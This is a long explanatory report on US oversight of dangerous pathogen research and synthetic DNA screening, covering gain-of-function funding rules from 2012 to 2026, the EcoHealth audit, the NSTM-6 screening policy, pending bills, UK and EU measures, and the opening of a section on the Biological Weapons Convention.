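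Supporters of the experiments argued that the results showed H5N1 could become a pandemic virus and helped health officials know which changes to look for in birds. Critics replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, which would limit the value of the warning, and that an accident with the laboratory strain could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent. The two sides disagreed about probabilities that nobody had measured. By the time of publication, the virus existed and several dozen people knew how to make it, so a review at that point could control only the written account.

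### From a list to a pause

In March 2012, while the dispute continued, the government told its agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they funded. A September 2014 policy required universities to make the first assessment, starting a year later. Both policies covered only projects that used one of 15 named agents and toxins and could produce one of seven kinds of result.

This double test was fairly easy to apply, but it had an obvious gap. The list included highly pathogenic bird flu but not the SARS virus, so the policy did not cover an experiment that made a SARS-like virus spread more easily.

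A broader measure followed in October 2014, three months after CDC's anthrax and flu accidents became public. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted 10 of them. MERS researchers had objected strongly, because ordinary mice do not catch the virus and they needed a version that did infect mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines. The MERS work is the best evidence that a rule based on how an experiment changes a virus can restrict useful research that poses little danger to people. The high rate of exemptions could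 also mean that NIH was lenient with its own grantees, but all the exempted projects concerned flu or MERS, where the medical need was plain.

### Three projects in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that are likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. A funding agency such as NIH had to send a proposal to a panel of department officials if it reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use one of these pathogens. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

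By the time GAO reviewed the framework in January 2023, the panel had examined three projects. It had approved work by both groups from the 2011 dispute. The public learned of those approvals only when the journal *Science* reported them in February 2019.

Three projects is very few for an agency that funds tens of thousands. The projects halted in 2014 suggest that a lack of proposals doesn't explain the low number, although the comparison is imperfect because the pause used a different definition and scientists may have abandoned the field during its three years. The federal advisory board also concluded in early 2023 that the framework's definition was too narrow and could miss risky research.

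More fundamentally, GAO found that the department had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two NIH officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it without either breaking a rule. GAO recommended that the department write a standard and tell Congress, researchers and the public more about the review, including the reviewers' expertise. Without that information, outsiders could not judge whether the panel was independent of the agencies that sent it proposals.

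### The EcoHealth grants

The best-documented case of a project that NIH did not refer involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses and passed part of its grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth, totaling about $8 million. The audit examined how NIH and EcoHealth monitored the work. It did not investigate the origin of COVID-19, and its findings do not depend on the answer.

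NIH had decided that the coronavirus research was not reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so the panel never saw it. But NIH did see some risk, and it required EcoHealth to tell it at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. The inspector general found that NIH gave EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply.

Enforcing the condition then depended on reports from the grantee, EcoHealth. One annual report was due in 2019, but NIH did not follow up for nearly two years. After receiving the report, NIH concluded that a virus had exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disputed that it had broken the condition. The inspector general concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research more effectively and that EcoHealth had not monitored its partners well enough.

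Auditors picked these grants because of intense public interest, so the case is not evidence of how often NIH lost track of risky projects. But it shows that a careful decision at the start does little good if nobody checks what happens afterwards. NIH had recognised the hazard and written a sensible safeguard, which failed because nobody sent a routine reminder about a late report.

The penalty was severe, but it came late. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the report was due, it barred EcoHealth from receiving federal funds for five years.

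### A replacement that hardly began

In May 2024 the White House published a policy meant to correct several of these faults. It merged the separate rules for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into one system with two categories, and it applied across the government instead of only to the health department. The Congressional Research Service expected it to bring more projects under review. The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, which gave institutions a year to prepare.

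On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order also called for an end to such funding for foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China. Another part of the order dealt with synthetic DNA screening. On 7 May, NIH (2025) withdrew the notice that would have implemented the 2024 policy for its grantees.

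In a notice of 18 June 2025, NIH then required every grantee to review all its NIH-funded projects, and even its unfunded collaborations, for work that met the new definition, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The government had rejected the old rules as too weak, but its first step, like those rules, relied on grantees to identify the research themselves.

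The order gave the science office 120 days to write the new policy, so it was due on 2 September 2025. The office approved it on 20 July 2026 and the government released it on 28 July, more than ten months late. During that time, researchers whose work might fall under the ban had no settled procedure to show that it did not.

### What the 2026 policy bans and what it reviews

The new policy lists seven outcomes of concern:

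- a biological agent that does more harm
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or an agent that tests cannot detect
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in the hosts or tissues that the agent infects
- a human, animal or plant population that is more susceptible
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

A project is dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or poses a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Without the second condition, the fifth outcome would cover adapting a human virus to mice, the problem the MERS researchers complained about in 2014. A footnote extends the first outcome to mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

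| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after a central review confirms that it does not meet the banned definition |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other foreign research that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

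Most of the difficult decisions will fall in the second row. If a scientist thinks a project might qualify, the scientist and a review committee at the institution write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that the banned outcome will not occur, because better containment does not make banned work acceptable.

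The papers then go to a single review body for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. For a declared emergency or a project critical to national security, officials can ask for a review within 30 days. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

In some ways this body is a clear improvement on the 2017 panel. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly account of its recommendations. Its members must include experts in biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and national security as well as microbiology. But under the policy, the funding agencies and other departments must set it up, and its members will include officials, so its independence will depend on who sits on it and the charter it writes for itself. In 2024 senators considered a bill that would have created a research security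 board by law.

Committees inside institutions have changed less. Their members cannot have a conflict of interest with the research they review, but they can all work for the same university. The policy only encourages institutions to include local residents, whereas a biosafety committee must have two members from outside the institution.

The policy's rules on foreign research respond to problems like those in the EcoHealth case. The policy now prohibits grants that pay a laboratory in a country of concern, so nobody would need to pursue reports on them. In other countries, the funding agency must make sure that the institution meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards. This is hard to check from another continent, and the policy lets each agency choose its own method.

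Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern. The exemption ends when a scientist proposes to make an agent designed in such research.

### Penalties and the incentive to look

Besides the five-year funding ban, violators can face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money by deception. Every award must state, in the act's terms, that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The government can recover three times its losses, and an employee who reports the deception can share in the money. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary for institutions, lists such claims among the main enforcement risks.

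Rewards for informers could improve detection, which has been a weak point of laboratory oversight. An outside watchdog exposed Texas A&M's unreported infection, but a laboratory technician would have known about it much sooner.

Audits of negative answers also help. If the review body audited the full 25% that the policy allows, chosen at random, a scientist who gave one false answer a year for four years would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having at least one of them audited. The auditor would still have to recognise the danger from the paperwork.

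The treatment of unexpected results is harder to defend. If one seems to meet the banned definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours, which is sensible. But failing to recognise such a result can bring the same funding ban as failing to report it. Even a careful scientist who reports everything he or she notices could miss one, and with a vague definition the safest course may be to leave the field.

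### Whether the policy has taken effect

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the government planned to put the policy into practice in mid-November 2026. There is in fact no single starting date. The deadlines run from 20 July:

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The central review body |
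| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Lists of foreign entities of concern; guidance from funding agencies |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Review committees and a responsible official at each institution; new terms in grants and contracts |

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH adopted the shorter period in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

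NIH probably missed that date. On 24 November, a week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and told its researchers that potential gain-of-function work remained paused until NIH set its requirements. This is evidence from one institution about one funder, and a university's list can lag behind the agency. But the same page already included an NIH notice from 16 November, so Harvard was keeping it up to date.

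The suspension that began in May 2025 continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. A delay therefore holds up borderline projects, which cannot restart however safe they may turn out to be, but it does not leave dangerous research unregulated. By late November 2026 the suspension had lasted more than 18 months, about half as long as the pause that began in 2014.

### Preparedness and the width of the ban

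The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the scientists affected, objected as soon as the policy appeared. It argued that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping them would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe instead of risking a ban on work to detect, prevent and treat illness.

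The government replies that it has not banned the development of essential medical products or countermeasures, and that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research. It describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. This answers part of ASM's objection. A company testing a vaccine has little to fear, but the protection is less clear for the earlier research that identifies which viruses are a threat. The emergency procedure does not help much, because it speeds up the review of borderline projects but does not lift the ban on the others.

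Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, calls ASM's warning "nonsense" because the seven outcomes mostly come from a 2004 National Academies report, which scientists have had more than twenty years to get used to. He thinks the rules give researchers time to reflect and put responsibility on the people who understand the experiments best. He also rejects the suggestion that the policy aims to discourage infectious disease research in general, arguing that NIH, which funds that research, has no reason to want this.

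The appeal to the 2004 report is weaker than it looks. The National Academies proposed that experts discuss experiments in its seven categories before they began, not that all such experiments be banned. A broad category does little harm if it only prompts a discussion, but much more if it is used to decide whether the work can happen at all. The argument about NIH's motives is also irrelevant, because a vague rule with heavy penalties can discourage research that nobody meant to stop.

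ASM's prediction is also unproven. Nobody has shown that work of this kind led to a vaccine or treatment that other methods could not have produced, and such proof would be hard to find. Critics and supporters of the ban are both comparing a possible benefit with a possible accident.

ASM has a stronger case when it criticises the policy's wording. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary for environmental journalists. A "substantial risk" makes a project illegal to fund and a "non-trivial likelihood" sends it for review, but the policy attaches no number to either term. If experts put the chance of a banned outcome at 5%, one committee could reasonably call that substantial and another merely non-trivial. GAO had criticised the 2017 framework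 for much the same fault.

RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) recommends that the agencies make decisions transparently, using objective criteria for what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to its subtitle, both human experts and AI systems could use the criteria to review proposals.

The agencies could test such criteria before relying on them. They could give the same fifty old proposals to several committees, once with the present definition and once with RAND's criteria, and count how often the committees agreed. The set should include some projects whose results are already known, so that the agencies could also count how many of the dangerous ones each method missed. Otherwise, the committees could agree only because they all made the same mistake, as they would have done with a SARS-like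 virus under the list of 15 agents.

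## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Funding review depends heavily on what scientists write about their own plans. Synthesis screening adds a check by an outsider, the company that makes the DNA. Many laboratories order genes from such companies, which can examine a requested sequence before making it. The company gains nothing from the experiment itself, though it does profit from the sale.

Suppliers also make RNA, so the policies refer to nucleic acids, the chemical family that includes DNA and RNA. Some manufacturers sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

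### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a test for a virus on the select agent list and orders one of the virus's genes. The supplier belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, and follows its screening protocol, which Epstein and colleagues describe.

The laboratory submits the sequence with the name of its institution, a shipping address and contact details. The supplier checks the customer's name against national databases. Software compares the sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public collection of genetic sequences. It also compares the protein the DNA would produce with known proteins.

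Most orders presumably match nothing of concern and go into production. This one matches a regulated virus, so it goes to a human expert, who can accept it, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. The expert would probably ask what the gene is for and confirm that the laboratory does this kind of work. Consortium members promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories that demonstrably do legitimate research.

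The supplier ships the gene if the answers are satisfactory. Otherwise, it refuses the order, and government guidance advises it to contact the FBI. Consortium members keep the screening records for at least eight years.

People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous organisms, so a match is not evidence of bad intent. Suppliers use the sequence check to identify orders that need attention and the customer check to decide whether to fill them. Some people now propose customer checks for AI services too.

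Reporting a customer is hard for a company because customers expect confidentiality and an unusual sequence may be a valuable trade secret. SecureDNA, a free screening system that grew out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses part of this problem by encrypting both the order and the database before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

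In 2024 Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies and found that they treated every order as suspect until the checks were complete. The companies differed in how sensitive their software was and how they monitored their own performance. Kane and Parker blamed these differences on a lack of standardised oversight.

### False alarms and their cost

False alarms, or harmless orders that the software flags, are common because related organisms share many genes. A gene from a harmless microbe can therefore look much like one from a dangerous relative.

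Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. A supplier might receive 100,000 orders a year, ten of which it should refuse. If its software flags nine of those ten and 1% of the harmless orders, its experts would have about 1,009 orders to review, fewer than one in a hundred of them dangerous. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person more than half a working year. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every dangerous order may also become careless.

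The supplier could make its software less sensitive, but the software might then miss more of the ten. The supplier could also drop the human review. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a fixed list of sequences, with no expert involved. This would have been faster and cheaper than the checks many companies already made, but less comprehensive. After criticism, they withdrew it within months.

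The financial pressure behind that proposal remains. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but expert labor is still expensive, so review takes up a growing share of the price. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, companies and other respondents said that a government database of sequences, annotated with the danger of each, would be one of the best ways to cut screening costs. Without one, suppliers had interpreted the guidance in different ways. Others later warned that a public database would itself be hazardous.

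Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, acknowledges that screening is costly, delays some customers' orders and occasionally loses a sale (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). His larger complaint is that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order.

### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

| Measure | Main content | Force |
|---|---|---|
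| IGSC protocol, 2009; revised 2017, 2020 and 2024 | Screening of sequences and customers, records, refusal and reporting | Promise by members |
| Health department guidance, October 2010 | The same for double-stranded DNA, looking for regulated pathogens and toxins | Voluntary |
| Revised guidance, October 2023 | Adds RNA, single-stranded DNA, benchtop synthesizers, resellers, users, and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms | Voluntary |
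| White House framework, April 2024; revised that September | Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that declare their compliance | Funding condition, due to start on 26 April 2025 |
| NSTM-6, November 2026 | Federally funded researchers buy only from certified suppliers, which NIST tests | Funding condition, phased in by October 2027 |

Industry took the first steps, partly to make sure any later regulation would be sensible. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier, and companies saw how badly a scandal could hurt them all. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer and agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

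That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening and a requirement that recipients of federal money buy only from suppliers that met them. The government preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and did not require a new regulator. A purchasing rule like the one the board recommended did not reach its start date until more than 18 years later.

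Five companies founded the IGSC in November 2009, eight days before the health department published its draft guidance. Some companies thought the final guidance, published in 2010, set a lower standard than the industry already met. The guidance seems to have worked fairly well among established suppliers. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, reported that voluntary compliance was widespread. The institute also noted that federal grantees made up a very large share of American customers, so a rule on their purchases would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply.

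The guidance then stayed the same for 13 years. In 2018 Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that experts had considered too difficult to build. Officials began a review that year, let it lapse, and restarted it in 2020. The review led to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which combined baseline standards for suppliers with best practices for everyone else involved.

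The first binding rule came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence (Executive Order 14110). It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and funding agencies to make it a condition of their grants. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six duties that suppliers had under the framework: to declare that they complied, screen orders, check customers who wanted sequences of concern, report potentially illegitimate orders, keep records and protect their data.

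Suppliers certified themselves. The executive order had asked NIST for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for stress tests, but neither agency had delivered when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The framework's first draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. After complaints about false alarms, the final version covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This settled the dispute, at least for a while, and should mean fewer unnecessary reviews. But scientists don't know what every gene does, so the narrower definition could leave out some dangerous sequences.

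### What applied between May 2025 and November 2026

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's starting date, Executive Order 14292 suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for the framework to be replaced within 90 days. The replacement appeared in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and published accounts disagree about what the rules were in the meantime.

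Sources disagree about whether the order ended the framework. Epstein and colleagues write that the order rescinded it, leaving a gap in screening policy, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likewise says that the administration "nixed" it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says that the framework stayed in effect until it was revised. Some people in the industry acted as if it still applied. Eurofins Genomics, a supplier, warned customers in its notice *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* of stricter requirements from October 2026. As late as 2 October, a lawyer treated the stricter stage as due to begin on 13 October and complained that the promised guidance had not appeared (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

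The 2024 screening framework probably survived on paper, because an instruction to revise or replace a rule does not cancel it. The best evidence is a notice from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which says that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and that an update will follow. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the government's order in the same terms.

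It had little practical force, though, because the executive order behind it was no longer in force, the replacement was overdue, and nobody had an official method for checking whether suppliers complied. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were unsure which rules applied, and some thought the 2023 guidance had lapsed, although no one had withdrawn it.

For those 18 months, screening in the United States was effectively voluntary. Many suppliers kept screening because of their promises to the consortium, their reputations and their possible liability. Separate laws on select agents and exports still applied. It is still legally unsettled whether a grantee would have broken a funding condition by buying from a supplier that did no screening.

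### The claim that members cover 80% of the market

Supporters of voluntary screening often say that IGSC members account for about 80% of the market. The consortium appears to have produced this figure, probably in its early years, as an estimate of its members' share of global gene synthesis capacity. People usually cite it without a date or method, so outsiders cannot check it.

Since the IGSC began with five companies, large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined it, but many other companies have entered the business. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34%. With these changes, the 80% figure could now be too high or too low.

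The figure is a share of the capacity to make genes, so it also excludes short pieces of DNA, which account for a growing number of purchases, and DNA that laboratories make on their own machines. It does not measure how well members screen. It is believable as a rough statement that most large suppliers do some screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders while smaller ones were inconsistent.

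The screened share of sales understates the risk from small suppliers. Suppose one company sells 80% of all synthetic DNA and screens every order, while 20 small companies sell 1% each and screen nothing. Then 80% of sales are screened, but a malicious buyer can still order from any of the 20 small companies. This is presumably why Monrad and colleagues count companies rather than sales in their 2030 target.

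### When a refused buyer can go elsewhere

Refusing a dangerous order protects the public only if every other supplier also refuses it. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is *r*ⁿ. With five suppliers and *r* = 0.8, that chance is about 33%, so a buyer who tries all five has about a two-in-three chance of getting the DNA.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | All of 2 refuse | All of 5 refuse | All of 10 refuse |
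|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Real suppliers are not independent, because those that use the same software will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five would refuse the same 80% of dangerous orders, and the other 20% would get through at the first attempt. Buyers also do not choose suppliers at random. A buyer who knows of one supplier that never screens can order there, so screening by the others gives no protection.

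Even the 2030 targets look less reassuring by this arithmetic. If 80% of companies screened orders and 90% of those recognised a dangerous sequence, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 72% of the time. Five suppliers chosen at random would all catch it only 19% of the time. The targets also call for secrecy, but that would not stop a buyer from finding, by chance, a supplier that would miss the sequence.

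Reporting refused orders to the authorities helps more. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 50% chance that the authorities stop the buyer before the next order. The chance of getting the DNA from one of five suppliers is then 0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴), or 33%, down from 67%. Suppliers would not have to recognise any more sequences. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed a similar system in 2004, with a clearing house that would investigate suspicious orders across suppliers and contact the police. The consortium's members screen to a common standard, but each member decides whether to fill its own orders.

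### The MIT test and the law

In October 2023, MIT researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped material they should have questioned. With so few refusals, the test provides no evidence that members were more careful than other suppliers.

The consortium called the study misleading. It argued that its members knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and had carried out both the sequence and the customer checks correctly. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that a stranger could have bought the same material just as easily, because a connection to a respected university tells a supplier something useful about a customer.

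But the objection is weaker when the threat is an insider, such as the laboratory employee whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, because a supplier can learn little about one person's intentions from a university address. A more informative test would be to send the same orders from familiar and unfamiliar customers and compare how often suppliers asked questions.

American law did not require suppliers to screen. The IGSC's protocol acknowledges this but warns members that they could be liable if they sent a regulated sequence to a customer without authorisation. The select agent rules cover some viral genomes and toxin genes, and export rules cover some sales abroad. A 2004 law makes it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

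Screening software has also had to keep up with new design tools. In October 2025, a team from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organisations reported that some screening software missed AI-designed proteins, but that it flagged 97% of the dangerous test orders after fixes.

Experts disagree about how much screening matters. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that thinks screening requirements are largely for show, because universities already supervise their researchers and because making a pathogen takes practical skills that nobody can buy online. Another group values screening mainly because it protects a useful industry from scandal and lawsuits. A third fears that AI advice and better tools will let many more people attempt an attack. The first group's point about supervision holds for universities, but not for a buyer who works alone. Its point about skills is stronger, though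 it will weaken if AI makes those skills easier to acquire.

### The November 2026 policy

The *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, or NSTM-6, replaces suppliers' own declarations with outside tests. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, federally funded buyers must get DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

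NIST must write the standards for screening, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, set reporting procedures, and test the software and the suppliers. A single official list would remove a cause of inconsistency that companies have complained about since at least 2020.

The policy also changes reporting by having screening services send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. This should make reporting a customer less commercially awkward, and it could let the authorities see flagged orders from different suppliers together. It could also overwhelm them with false alarms, so NIST's standards for reporting are important.

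Benchtop synthesizers may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that this rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back older machines or accept them as trade-ins. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

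The penalties resemble those for dangerous gain-of-function research, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT testers, expects university biosafety staff to have a heavy workload.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last deadline in October 2027. NIST may not be able to keep to that schedule, because its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Suppliers cannot use verified software until NIST has verified some, so a delay would also hold up suppliers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but said NIST must do a lot in a short time without assured funding. NIST did not finish its specifications under the 2023 order, but Mehta and Hopkins report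 that it has spent several years developing ways to measure what screening software can detect, with encouraging results.

The largest limitation is coverage, because buyers without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, but warns that no official figures exist. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* says that about 25% of American research on human pathogens takes place without federal money. Neither figure measures the share of orders or shows where a person with bad intentions would buy DNA.

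Once suppliers have paid for a screening system, many may choose to screen every customer, as Esvelt hopes. But nothing requires them to, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. The policy is also an executive one, so a later president could change it as easily as the last two presidents changed their predecessors' rules.

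### Bills to cover every supplier

Only Congress can close this gap for the whole country. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the leading Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. It would have the Department of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the DNA. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers.

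The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills were still pending on 12 November 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged their sponsors to merge them and aim to get the result enacted early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce these if they don't pass by early January 2027.

The proposal has unusually broad support. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. On 3 June 2026, scientists, security experts and technology executives published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies can easily support this rule because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. The suppliers' support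 is therefore more persuasive, though they would also benefit, because a legal duty would stop competitors from undercutting them and large companies can comply more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the big suppliers, and suggest that public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce this risk.

States have also acted. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system, and asks the University of California, to adopt guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. AB 1864, which Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced in February 2026, would go much further and require suppliers and equipment makers to screen. Mehta and Hopkins's October review still lists it as a bill. Gammack praises California for acting but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer. The Maryland Tech Council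 made the same argument in 2021 against a state bill with fines of up to $1,000 a day, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it. The objection has some force because suppliers sell across state lines, but it is an argument for a federal law, which Congress has not passed.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom issued guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It applies to every supplier and user in the country, whoever funds them, but it is voluntary. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. The European Commission proposed a much stronger rule in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act.

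| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | NSTM-6, November 2026 | Guidance, October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 |
| Reach | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | All suppliers and users | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| Checks on suppliers | NIST tests | No comparable system | Audits by member states, according to risk |
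| Maximum penalty | Five years without federal funding, plus possible fraud claims | None in the guidance | 5% of annual global revenue |
| Status | Phased start to October 2027 | In use | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The European proposal has the best coverage on paper, and it would fine suppliers directly, whereas American penalties fall mainly on the institutions that buy the DNA. But the United States has a policy in place, while the EU's is still a draft that could change. Enforcement of the EU rules would also depend on how thoroughly each member state carried out its audits.

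American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. The United States accounts for roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want federally funded customers will have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That seems optimistic for NSTM-6. If three-quarters of American purchases came from federally funded buyers, the policy would directly cover only about 22–30% of the world's purchases. Any further effect would depend on suppliers choosing to screen orders that the policy doesn't cover.

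## The Biological Weapons Convention and other international rules

Laboratory licences, funding conditions and DNA screening let a government control people within its reach, but they do not stop a government that wants biological weapons itself. Governments have run by far the largest known biological weapons programmes. The main international rule against those programmes is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

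The treaty has 189 members. Only eight states have not joined, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting report *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). They include Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Israel, which has done neither.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to make weapons or equipment for delivering such agents or toxins. An older treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, bans the use of biological weapons in war.

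CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the BWC prohibits all relevant material unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. Unlike FSAP's list of named agents, it covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered or made.

The disadvantage is that anyone checking compliance has to judge intentions. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can both grow bacteria in large tanks. A scientist who studies how a microbe evades a vaccine may be working on a better vaccine or a better weapon. Quantity is sometimes a useful clue, because no peaceful work requires a tonne of anthrax, but a country could keep a small stock and expand it later.

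Even honest defensive work can look suspicious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment, and planned to make a type of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials described all three as defensive research. That may well have been true, but the United States probably would not have accepted the same explanation from Iraq.

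### Five officials and no inspectors

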